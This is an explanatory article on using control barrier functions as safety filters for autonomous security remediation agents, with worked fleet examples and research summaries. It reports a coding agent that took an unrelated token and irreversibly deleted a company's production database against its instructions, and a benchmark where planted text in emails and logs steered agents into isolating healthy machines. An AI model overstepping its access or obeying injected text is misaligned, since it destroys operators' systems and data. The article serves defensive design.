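# Control barrier functions as safety constraints on autonomous security remediation agents

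## What security remediation agents do and how they cause harm

A security remediation agent is software that chooses and carries out repairs or containment after a security finding. It may cut an infected machine off from the network, revoke a stolen credential or install a patch, in some deployments without waiting for a person. A control barrier function (CBF), a tool from control engineering, sets a mathematical condition on how a system may change next. A system that meets the condition at every moment never leaves a chosen set of acceptable states. Applying such a condition to a remediation agent's actions could let it act at machine speed while preventing it from taking down half the servers to contain one infection.

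As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of a CBF on an agent that repairs ordinary computer networks. The case for using one therefore rests on control theory, studies of physical systems under cyberattack, mathematical models of spreading infection, and filters for other AI agents that act through software tools. The closest security research is Hammar's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*. It treats intrusion response as an optimal control problem, in which a defender steers a network towards a stated objective.

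### From alert to repair

A security remediation agent starts work when a detector sends an alert, for example that a server has begun to contact an address that criminals use. The agent gathers logs and other evidence to work out what has happened, picks an action, carries it out through an administrative interface and checks whether the problem has gone. If it has not, the agent repeats these steps.

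TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a column by a co-founder of the security vendor Mondoo, calls for a written change plan before each repair, listing the affected machines and the exact commands. After the repair, it calls for a new scan and a health check on the service, with a rollback if either fails. According to the column, many organisations still run such agents in observation mode or keep them away from live systems because their security staff worry about what happens when a repair goes wrong.

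The usual repairs give some ground for that worry, since nearly every one of them can also interrupt legitimate work.

| Action | Effect on the attacker | Possible effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | Cuts an infected machine off from the others | Removes everything that ran on that machine |
| Revoke a credential | Ends access through a stolen password, key or certificate | Locks out people and programs that share it |
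| Change a firewall rule | Blocks traffic to or from a hostile address | Blocks legitimate traffic that matches the rule |
| Install a patch | Closes the flaw | Breaks software that relied on the old behaviour |
| Restart a machine | Ends malicious processes that live only in memory | Interrupts users, and the machine may not come back up |
| Restore from backup | Replaces altered files with clean ones | Loses whatever changed since the backup |

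### Two kinds of agent

An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts with no knowledge of security. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favors the actions that earn more. This takes thousands of attempts, which no operator could allow on a live network. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform that trains agents off the live network. The platform builds a "digital twin", a virtual replica that runs the same software as the real network, and stages attacks on it. It then uses the resulting logs to estimate a simpler statistical model. The agent trains in that model, where a step takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and is then tested on the twin.

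Hammar tried the method on four tasks: controlling traffic flows, moving machines between network zones, adding replicas of a service and recovering compromised replicas. The learned strategies clearly outperformed fixed rules, such as one that blocks traffic once the estimated probability of a compromise passes 0.75. They did only slightly worse on the digital twin than in the simulation. Hammar did not test them in production for safety and operational reasons.

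*AutoGuard* (Anugula, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to the pipelines through which companies build and release software. After the learned model chooses an action, a second component turns it into a sequence of commands and simulates them. This component seeks approval if the predicted disruption exceeds a threshold, then runs the commands, verifies the outcome and rolls back on failure. The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is poor. The trial took place in a simulated pipeline, part of the paper's introduction describes an unrelated data-backup system, and the headline gains do not match the paper's own table. The paper reports a 38% reduction in mean recovery time, but the table lists 87 seconds for *AutoGuard* and 132 for the better baseline, a reduction of 34%.

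Agents that use language models start from general knowledge and can read raw logs. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, trained a fairly small 14-billion-parameter model on 50,000 worked examples. The model tracks recovery as six true-or-false facts: whether the defender has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. At each turn it writes three candidate actions, simulates three possible recoveries for each, and selects the action with the shortest estimated recovery. It then compares the alerts that follow with the ones it predicted. If they differ greatly, a larger model, GPT-5.2, supplies a new hypothesis about the attacker's tactics.

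On logged incidents from four data sets, this agent recovered up to 23% faster than three general-purpose models. Gao and colleagues measured recovery time by counting one unit per action, one more for each action that GPT-5.2, as judge, found superfluous, and 20 for a plan that never reached recovery. Computing a five-action plan took about 20 minutes of real time. The prompt allows each of the six facts to change from false to true but never back. This matters for safety because it means the agent cannot represent a repair that undoes earlier progress, such as a late patch that brings down a service the agent had already restored.

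### Acting too little and acting too much

An agent can cause harm by doing too little, which leaves an intruder free to move from machine to machine, or by doing too much, which causes an outage. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) explains that patching brings these two harms into conflict. A quick fix closes the known hole but may break a system if it hasn't been fully tested there. Testing takes time, and attackers may begin to exploit some flaws within days of disclosure. The number of fixes has also risen steeply, largely because AI now finds so many flaws. Microsoft's November 2026 security release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier.

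Several outages occurred in the same month. According to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported failures the next day.

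It is uncertain how much hurried patching contributed to the outages. The clearest attribution came from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who tied the NSA's outage to patches for a flaw in PHP, a widely used web language. Some systems did not come back up after the patches, as Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reported. Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to hurried patching more broadly, while Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said only that she suspected it in the NSA's case; Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, relays both from the Financial Times. Other outages seem to have had more ordinary causes. Microsoft named a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to deploy in the summer, and the Transportation Department blamed a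 router installed during a cable replacement. No report shows an autonomous agent applying the patches, and Microsoft expressly ruled out AI agents as the cause of its failure. The outages illustrate how repairs can disrupt a running system, whoever makes them, but they do not measure how often agents err.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had no security role, but it was attempting a repair. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. During a routine task, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and searched for an access token. It found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's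 hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and, by Crane's account, also deleted the backups.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it gave authority over the whole account. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company's programming interface treated the request like any other with a valid token and deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data, and its programming interface now imposes the same delay.

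Two safeguards were in place during those nine seconds. The agent's instructions forbade destructive actions but could not prevent them, and the interface checked only whether the token gave the right to make the request. Neither safeguard checked what state the deletion would leave the company in.

### How often agents contain the wrong target

Measuring how often agents cause harm requires a controlled test, and *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) provides one for language-model agents. Each episode simulates one incident over at most 15 steps. The attacker, a language model confined to a fixed sequence of moves, sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, spreads to other machines, reaches data and tries to steal it. The defending agent can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a host, block a domain, reset a user's account and file a report. It earns credit towards the containment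 score only for actions it executes, not for describing the right response. Some emails and logs contain planted text meant to steer the agent towards the wrong target.

Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containment actions that followed a look at trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
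| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

The third column counts episodes with at least one wrong containment. The share of individual actions that were wrong was lower, with about 0.43 wrong actions for every correct one in all four models. The last column shows that in three of the four models, most containment actions came before the agent had fetched any trusted evidence about the target.

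Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with partial restraint because it waited longest and erred in the fewest episodes. Much of that advantage comes from acting less often. Among episodes in which a model contained anything, Sonnet made a wrong containment in 72%, DeepSeek in 70%, Gemini in 77% and GPT-5.2 in 83%. Sonnet also took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, which causes harm by leaving the threat uncontained.

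Newer models have replaced all four, the samples are small, and the test covers only one type of incident without real malware, so the exact rates don't show how current products perform. The pattern is more informative. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but many also acted against healthy targets, which better detection alone would not have prevented.

The scoring gave one point for a correct containment and deducted half a point for a wrong one, up to a cap, with no penalty for a missed containment. DeepSeek had the highest average reward, with wrong containments in 65% of its episodes, and Sonnet had the lowest. Barnes warns against using the total score to judge whether an agent is ready for deployment.

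### States, actions and a fleet of 100 servers

Control theory has terms for the parts of this problem. The *state* is the set of numbers or facts about the system at one moment that matter for safety. An *action* is whatever the agent does next. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes, given the current state and the action; in CSLE, the change also depends on the attacker's action and chance. A *policy*, which Hammar calls a strategy, is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. The *safe set* is the set of acceptable states. A *safety filter* is a component between the agent and the system that lets safe proposed actions through and changes or blocks the others.

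For example, a company runs 100 servers. At least 80 must stay in service for its customers, and at most ten (10% of the fleet) may be infected. The state consists of S, the number of servers in service, and I, the number of those that are infected. Isolating a server lowers S by one, and also lowers I by one if the server was infected. The safe set contains every state in which S is at least 80 and I is at most 10. The company can therefore lose S − 80 more servers from service and tolerate 10 − I more infections without leaving the safe set.

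Suppose 96 servers are in service and six are infected. A detector flags 20 servers, including all six. An agent that isolates all 20 ends the infection but leaves 76 in service, four below the limit. An agent that waits for better evidence keeps all 96 in service, but if each infected server infects one more every hour, 12 are infected after the first hour. A safety filter could reduce the proposed isolation from 20 servers to 16. That would leave 80 in service, at most four of them infected, and at most eight infected an hour later. Both limits would hold, and the agent would have an hour to clean some of the isolated servers and return them to service.

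The filter in this example needs values for S, I and the rate of spread. S can be counted, but I and the rate of spread are estimated from alerts, which an attacker may tamper with.

A reward can express the same two concerns without enforcing either limit. In CSLE's recovery task, Hammar penalizes the agent two units for each compromised replica it leaves alone and one unit for each healthy replica it recovers. If a server is infected with probability q, the expected penalty over a single step is 2q for leaving it alone and 1 − q for recovering it, so recovery has the lower penalty whenever q exceeds one third. If a burst of alerts puts 30 servers at q = 0.4, recovery has the lower expected penalty for each of them. If the agent then takes all 30 down for repair together, the number of servers in service falls from 96 to 66. The total penalty is a sum over individual servers, and no term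 depends on how many are out at once.

CSLE's replication task requires service to be available for at least a chosen fraction of the time over the long run. A 99.9% requirement still permits almost nine hours of outage a year, all of which could fall on one day. A barrier condition instead applies at every step and limits how much of the remaining margin, in spare servers or tolerable infections, the next action may use up.

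## The barrier condition and what it guarantees

A barrier condition uses a *safety margin* h(x) to measure how far the system is from leaving the safe set. The margin is a function of the state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the fleet of 100 servers, an obvious choice is h = S − 80, the number of servers the company can still spare. This margin is 16 when 96 servers are in service, zero at 80 and −4 at 76. The limit on infections gives a separate margin, 10 − I, with its own barrier condition.

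The goal is *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Checking this directly would require following every path the system might take. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a suitable h makes it enough to check one state at a time. The theory was developed around moving machines such as cars, drones and walking robots, so the server figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

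### Nagumo's condition on the edge

A margin that changes continuously must pass through zero to go from positive to negative, so a system can leave the safe set only by crossing its edge. Mitio Nagumo based a theorem on this idea in 1942. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version of the German original.

Nagumo's theorem gives a condition under which a system without inputs can stay in a closed set of states. At every state on the set's boundary, the set must contain other states, arbitrarily close, in almost exactly the direction the system is moving. At least one trajectory from each starting state in the set then stays in it. Interior states meet the condition automatically because they have neighbours in the set in every direction.

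When a smooth function h describes the set, the test becomes a calculation. The margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · dx/dt

where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how strongly h responds to each component of the state, and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Nagumo's condition is that dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. On the edge, the margin may hold steady or grow, but it may not shrink. If the system has a controller, every state on the edge must offer at least one action that achieves this. With exactly 80 servers in service, for example, an agent may isolate servers only as fast as others return.

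Mathematicians and engineers rediscovered the condition several times, according to the history in Ames, Coogan and colleagues' *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). Bony and Brezis did so around 1970, and in the 2000s it reappeared in *barrier certificates*, functions that prove a system cannot reach an unsafe state, even if the system mixes continuous motion with sudden switches. The word "barrier" comes from optimisation, where a term added to the objective function keeps the solution out of forbidden regions.

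### From the edge to the whole set

A rule that applies only on the edge of the safe set doesn't restrict the controller until no margin is left, and then it takes full effect at once. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, warn that this can make the controller's output jump and leave it sensitive to model and sensor errors. Under such a rule, a remediation agent could isolate servers at full speed until 80 remained and would then have to stop immediately. If it had overcounted the remaining servers by one, it would already be outside the safe set.

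Barrier certificates required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, and the first definition of a "control barrier function" in effect did the same. This is safe but far too strict, because it prevents the margin h from ever shrinking, even when h is well above zero. Once 96 servers were in service, the number could never drop to 95, so the agent could isolate an infected server only if another came back at the same moment.

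Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the version now in general use. It lets the margin shrink, but ever more slowly as the margin runs out:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. According to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), engineers most often choose multiplication by a constant, the decay rate, so that the margin may lose at most a fixed fraction of itself per unit of time. On the edge, where h = 0, the condition becomes Nagumo's. The special case dh/dt ≥ −h had appeared earlier in viability theory, the branch of mathematics that extended Nagumo's work to systems with inputs.

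Ames's group first used functions such as 1/h, which grow without limit as the system nears the edge of the safe set. Such values are awkward for real-time software. The margin h stays finite and still has meaning after the system leaves the set.

Most of this literature writes the dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

which separates what happens anyway from what the action adds. If S is treated for the moment as a continuous quantity, the fleet fits this form.

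| Symbol | Meaning | In the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| x | The state | S, the number of servers in service |
| u | The action | Servers isolated per hour |
| f(x) | How the state changes if the agent does nothing | r, the number of servers that return to service per hour |
| g(x) | How strongly, and in which direction, the action changes the state | −1, since each isolation removes one server |
| h(x) | The safety margin | S − 80 |
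| α | The decay rate | 0.25 per hour |

Substituting the dynamics into the condition gives

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The function h is a *control barrier function* if, in every relevant state, at least one available action u satisfies this inequality. For the fleet, the inequality reduces to u ≤ r + 0.25(S − 80). With 96 servers in service and none returning, the agent may isolate up to four per hour. If two return every hour, it may isolate up to six. The agent may choose any action that satisfies the inequality. Because the inequality is linear in u, a filter can quickly replace an action that violates it with the nearest permitted one.

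The action must also affect h directly. If ∇h(x)·g(x) is zero, as it might be for a patch that does nothing until the next restart, the agent's action can't change whether the inequality holds. Engineers then have to build a different barrier function that accounts for the delayed effect. Ames and Xu's group gave a method for doing so in 2016, but it assumed that actions could be as large as necessary.

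### Why the system stays inside or comes back

The main theorem, as stated in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues, assumes a control barrier function h on a region that contains the safe set, with a gradient that is nonzero everywhere on the set's edge. Any controller whose actions always satisfy the barrier condition and vary smoothly enough with the state then keeps the system in the safe set. If the system starts outside the set but within the region, the same controller draws it back.

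The shortest proof of invariance goes through Nagumo: on the edge the condition gives dh/dt ≥ 0, so the system cannot cross. Konda and colleagues use a different argument that reveals more. Imagine a quantity y that starts at the same value as h and always shrinks as fast as the condition allows, so that dy/dt = −α(y). Whenever h and y are equal, h is falling no faster than y, so h never drops below it. If α is a constant decay rate, y decays exponentially, and therefore

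h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

The right-hand side approaches zero but never reaches it. At a decay rate of 0.25 per hour, a fleet that starts with 16 spare servers still has at least 5.9 after four hours, no matter how many the agent tries to isolate.

Outside the safe set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the condition requires the margin to grow. With 76 servers in service and the same decay rate, the agent must bring back at least one server per hour, net of any it isolates. Noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set, and Ames and Coogan's group count this return towards the set as a practical benefit. The property is also stronger than invariance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a set which attracts the system in this sense must be forward invariant.

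A safe set can be invariant without satisfying the barrier condition on both sides of its boundary. Konda's group give the example of dx/dt = x with h = x. A system that starts at zero or above stays there, while one that starts below zero moves further below it. No barrier condition with a strictly increasing α can hold on both sides of zero. Wang and colleagues define the condition only on the safe set, which guarantees that a system starting in the set stays there but not that one starting outside moves toward it. A remediation agent often starts in the middle of an incident, when too few servers may already be running, so its designers would need a condition that also holds outside the safe set.

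A converse theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the barrier condition does not rule out safe sets that a controller could maintain. Suppose that the safe set is compact (closed and bounded), that the gradient of h does not vanish on its edge, and that some suitable controller keeps the system inside. Then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α. To construct α, Ames, Xu and colleagues take each margin r and find the fastest fall in h that occurs under that controller at any margin from zero to r. This worst case is finite because the set is compact, and h does not fall on the edge, by Nagumo's theorem. Any strictly increasing function that starts at zero and lies above all these worst cases can serve as α.

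They also show that when the set is unbounded, there may be no α that works. In their example, with state variables x₁ and x₂, the margin h = x₂ − x₁² changes at the rate 1 + x₁h. On the edge, where h = 0, this rate is 1, so the system stays inside. But at any positive margin, x₁ can be arbitrarily negative, so h can fall arbitrarily fast and no α is large enough. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) adds that the example rules out only this h and leaves open whether another function describing the same set could succeed.

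Server counts lie between zero and the size of the fleet, so they meet the boundedness requirement. The converse guarantees only that some suitable α exists, so a designer who fixes the decay rate at 0.25 may still forbid harmless actions.

### An agent that acts in steps

Remediation agents issue separate commands and look at the result, so their systems change in jumps that can skip the point where the safety margin is zero. For example, an agent that isolates 20 of 96 servers at once takes the fleet's margin from 16 to −4 without passing through zero, so a condition that applied only at zero would never take effect.

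The discrete-time condition therefore limits the margin at the next step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

In *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, Agrawal and Sreenath (2017) developed barrier functions of this type to steer a two-legged robot around moving obstacles. The setting γ is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that smaller values keep the state further from the edge. At γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be safe. In *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, Sharma and Sivaranjani (2023) also allow γ = 0, which restores the rule that the margin may never shrink.

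The proof takes three lines, and *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives it in this form. Write h₀ for the starting margin and h₁, h₂ and so on for the margins after each step. Then

h₁ ≥ (1 − γ)h₀

h₂ ≥ (1 − γ)h₁ ≥ (1 − γ)²h₀

hₖ ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏh₀

Each line follows from the one before because 1 − γ is never negative, so multiplying both sides of an inequality by it preserves the inequality. If h₀ is zero or more, so is every later margin. The proof uses no derivatives and does not require the agent's actions to vary smoothly, which suits an agent that can only isolate a server or leave it alone.

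For the fleet, h = S − 80 and γ = 0.25. All 100 servers are in service at the start, no isolated server returns to service, and the agent isolates as many servers as the condition permits at every step.

| Servers in service | Margin h | 0.75 × h | Smallest permitted next margin | Servers left in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 95 |
| 95 | 15 | 11.25 | 12 | 92 |
| 92 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 89 |
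| 89 | 9 | 6.75 | 7 | 87 |
| 87 | 7 | 5.25 | 6 | 86 |
| 86 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 85 |
| 85 | 5 | 3.75 | 4 | 84 |
| 84 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 83 |
| 83 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 83 |

The server count stops falling at 83, although the company set its limit at 80. Isolating one more server would leave a margin of 2, below the required 2.25, and the agent can only isolate whole servers.

In general, the agent may remove γh servers, rounded down, and must stop once h is smaller than 1/γ. It would stop at 81 servers with γ = 0.5 and at 89 with γ = 0.1. The three servers above the limit that the agent cannot remove at γ = 0.25 still serve as a reserve, since up to three machines could crash before the fleet fell below its limit. A company that wanted the agent to use all the capacity down to 80 could define h as S − 77, but it would give up that reserve.

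Rounding works the other way when the fleet starts below its limit. From 76 servers, a margin of −4, the condition requires a margin of at least −3 at the next step, then −2.25, which rounds up to −2 because servers are whole units. The fleet goes through 77, 78 and 79 and reaches 80 after four steps, if the agent has servers it can return to service.

A small γ can also slow containment. In the incident described earlier, with 96 servers in service, γ = 1 lets the agent isolate 16 of the flagged servers at once, while γ = 0.25 allows only four. If those four are healthy, all six infected servers remain, and the infections pass the limit of ten within the hour. The condition on the infection margin would have to prevent the agent from choosing those four, and sometimes no action can satisfy both conditions.

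The effect of γ depends on the length of a step. At γ = 0.25, the agent in the table can use up 17 servers in eight hours if it acts hourly, or in eight minutes if it acts every minute. Wang and colleagues relate γ to a constant continuous-time decay rate α by 1 − γ = e^(−αΔt), where Δt is the length of a step. A decay rate of 0.25 per hour corresponds to γ = 0.22 for hourly steps and about 0.004 for one-minute steps. Because servers are whole units, an agent with the one-minute value could not isolate a single machine unless it had more than 240 to spare. Designers who shorten the step would therefore have to budget isolations over a longer period instead of just converting γ by the formula.

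Wang's group also caution that the discrete condition covers only the start and end of each step. An agent that restarted 25 of 100 servers at once and had them all running again before the next check would satisfy the condition, even though only 75 were in service between checks.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems hold only if the filter uses the true dynamics to predict the effect of an action. Suppose that isolating one server also stops four others that depend on it, but the filter's model omits these dependencies. With 96 servers in service and γ = 0.25, the filter permits four isolations, and its model predicts that 92 servers will remain. Instead, 20 stop working and 76 remain. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, gives the need for a very accurate model as one reason why barrier functions were less common on real robots than in theory. How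 much of the guarantee still holds depends on the size of the model's error.

The filter also requires accurate information about the present state, because the permitted action depends on the current margin. If three infections have gone unnoticed, the true infection margin is three lower than the calculated one, and the filter will permit more spread than the limit allows.

A further assumption is that the available actions are strong enough. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that if actions could be arbitrarily large and always affected the margin, every smooth h would be a control barrier function. Real actions have limits, so some choices of h fail. Suppose that each infected server infects others at a rate of one per hour, and that the agent can isolate at most three infected servers per hour. At ten infections, the number grows by ten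 per hour and the agent removes only three, so h = 10 − I fails the definition. The margin h = 3 − I passes, because at three infections the agent can just keep pace. The agent therefore has to enforce a much lower limit to guarantee that infections never exceed ten. The same problem arises with the racing car that Wang's group use as an example. The car can be well inside the track and still be going too fast to make the turn, so its margin has to depend on speed as well as position.

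The gradient of h must not vanish on the edge, so that h's rate of change reflects movement across it. Mathematicians call such an h *regular*. Konda's group show why this matters with h = x³ and dx/dt = −1. For a fleet, this means defining the margin as the cube of the number of spare servers while one server leaves every hour. The cube's rate of change is zero on the edge, and the condition holds throughout the safe set for a suitable α, yet servers keep leaving and the fleet falls below its limit. With the plain margin S − 80, the rate of change on the edge is −1, which violates the condition. Konda's group prove that h need not be regular if α is not infinitely steep at zero and the condition also holds beyond the edge.

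The continuous-time theorem also restricts the controller, usually by requiring *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a proportionate amount. This ensures that the system has exactly one future course from each state. Without such a restriction, Nagumo's 1942 result guarantees only that at least one course stays in the set, and others may leave it.

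A counterexample in *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) shows how the barrier condition can fail to keep an agent with on-off actions safe. The safe set is a disc, and the controller must push the state either up or down at full strength. At the rightmost point of the disc, both pushes run along the edge, so h does not change at that instant and the barrier condition holds. But the edge curves away, so either push immediately carries the state out of the disc. Wang's group state Nagumo's condition as sufficient for any closed and bounded range of actions, which this example shows is too broad when the range has gaps. The range has gaps for an agent that can only isolate a machine or leave it alone. This is a further reason to use the discrete-time condition, which tests the state an action leads to and would reject both pushes.

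Finally, the continuous-time theorem assumes that the controller responds without delay. Schilliger, Lew and colleagues (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC*, note that no digital controller can enforce a condition continuously, because it must measure, compute and then act. The equivalent assumption in discrete time is that the state does not change between measurement and action, or that the dynamics account for the change. If infections doubled every hour, a count of eight would pass the limit of ten in the roughly 20 minutes that Gao and colleagues' agent needed to compute a plan. A filter that checked the plan against the old count would still calculate a margin of two.

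## How a filter corrects the agent's proposed action

When an agent proposes an unsafe action, meaning one that violates the barrier condition, the safety filter must change or block it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement in aerospace. A *primary controller* produces the input desired for the task. The filter must keep the system safe and, as a second priority, keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one.

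The primary controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, because the filter uses only the controller's output. Engineers can therefore replace the controller without verifying the filter again, which would suit a company that changes the language model behind its remediation agent every few months. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that even with a filter, engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

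### One cycle of the filter

Suppose all 100 servers in the fleet are in service, γ is 0.25, and the agent wants to isolate nine servers. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The filter reads the state. With 100 servers in service, the margin S − 80 is 20.
2. It takes the proposed action, a command to isolate nine named servers.
3. It predicts the next state, which has 91 servers in service and a margin of 11.
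4. It tests the barrier condition. The next margin must be at least 0.75 × 20 = 15, so the proposal fails.
5. It replaces the proposal with one that passes, such as isolating five servers, and sends that to the network. A proposal that had passed would have gone through unchanged.

The cycle then repeats with a new reading. The filter must take this reading itself, because the one the agent used to make its plan may be out of date.

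### The nearest safe action

When an action is a quantity that can vary smoothly, such as a speed or a number of isolations per hour, the filter can look for the safe action nearest to the proposed one. With u_des for the proposed action, it solves

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² over u

subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones very quickly. With one constraint and no limits on the size of u, the answer has a closed form. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly more general version of it.

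To derive it, write a for ∇h(x)·g(x), which lists how strongly each component of the action raises the margin. Then measure how comfortably the proposed action meets the condition:

η = ∇h(x)·f(x) + a·u_des + α(h(x))

If η is zero or more, the proposal is safe and the filter leaves it alone. If η is negative, the filter must add a correction v for which a·v is at least −η. The product a·v can never exceed ‖a‖‖v‖, and it reaches that value only when v points in the same direction as a. The shortest sufficient correction therefore points along a and has length −η/‖a‖. Both cases fit in one formula:

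u* = u_des + max(0, −η) a/‖a‖²

The formula fails if a is zero while η is negative, because the action then doesn't affect the margin. If actions have limits, u* may fall outside them. A solver must then search within the limits, and there may be no solution.

For the fleet, a is −1. Suppose 96 servers are in service, none are returning, and the decay rate is 0.25 per hour. If the agent proposes isolating nine servers per hour, η = 4 − 9 = −5. The filter subtracts five from the proposed rate and allows the agent to isolate four per hour.

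*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* applies the same rule to an object that heads for a target behind a wall and must stop three metres from it. At a distance of x metres from the target, the controller commands a velocity of −0.5x, while the barrier condition requires a velocity of at least −3(x − 3). The filter applies the larger value. An object that starts at ten metres follows the controller until it reaches 3.6 metres, where the two values are equal and the filter begins to slow it.

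### When actions are a list of commands

Most repairs are all-or-nothing, such as revoking a credential or taking a machine off the network. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it may be impossible to define a distance between such discrete actions. If the filter rejects a restart of a database server, the nearest alternative could be to block the server's traffic, to restart it later or to do nothing. The designer has to settle this beforehand by assigning a penalty to each substitution.

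Counts of servers are easier, because the filter can cut the number to the largest that the condition permits, but it must still choose which servers to isolate. In the cycle above, isolating any five of the nine proposed servers leaves 95 in service, and there are 126 ways to choose the five. Suppose that four of the nine are infected. A random choice of five would include all four in only 5 of the 126 cases, and would include 2.2 of them on average. The filter could choose better by minimizing the total estimated probability of infection among the servers it drops from the proposal, which would make it isolate the five most likely to be infected. It could also add a penalty for isolating a server that the business depends on. The capacity margin contains no information about infection or business importance. A bad ranking would leave infected machines running even though the capacity limit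 was met.

A filter that rejects a command can substitute another, block it or ask the agent to try again. Krasowski and colleagues found that filters commonly substitute either a random safe action or a fixed failsafe action. Random choice helps an agent explore during training, but on a live network it could isolate a machine that no one suspects. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a design by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the agent ranks several actions and the filter executes the highest-ranked safe one. This design suits remediation better because agents such as Gao and colleagues' already write several candidate actions per turn.

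Blocking the proposed action is the simplest option, but doing nothing may also be unsafe. In the earlier incident with six infected servers, blocking the isolation outright would have let the infections exceed their limit within the hour. The filter therefore has to test doing nothing as it would any other action.

Some filters for language-model agents let the agent revise a rejected action, although they rely on a model's judgement instead of a barrier function. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a second model labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. After a refusal, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes a revised action, up to a fixed number of retries. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent decide whether to give up or revise, and checks any revision. A barrier filter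 could give more exact feedback, such as "at most five of these nine". It would also have to read the state again before each retry, because an infection keeps spreading while the agent reconsiders.

Experiments in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) show the limits of blocking. Agents were no more successful with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail model that only refuses, than without it. Adding a recovery policy helped little because LlamaGuard often detected danger too late to recover. A guardrail whose monitor and recovery policy were trained together intervened early enough to recover.

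### Every route to the system

The guarantee holds only if every action that reaches the system satisfies the condition, so a filter on one route does not protect against actions that take another. In the PocketOS incident, the delay built into Railway's dashboard did not protect the database because the agent used the API. Only the filter, not the remediation agent, should therefore hold a credential that can isolate machines directly. Scheduled patch jobs and human administrators also take servers out of service, so the filter must either check their actions too or reserve some margin for them.

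Several filters can also jointly permit too many isolations. Suppose five agents, each with its own filter, read the state at the same moment and find 100 servers in service. Each filter correctly permits five isolations. If the agents choose different servers, 75 remain in service, five below the limit.

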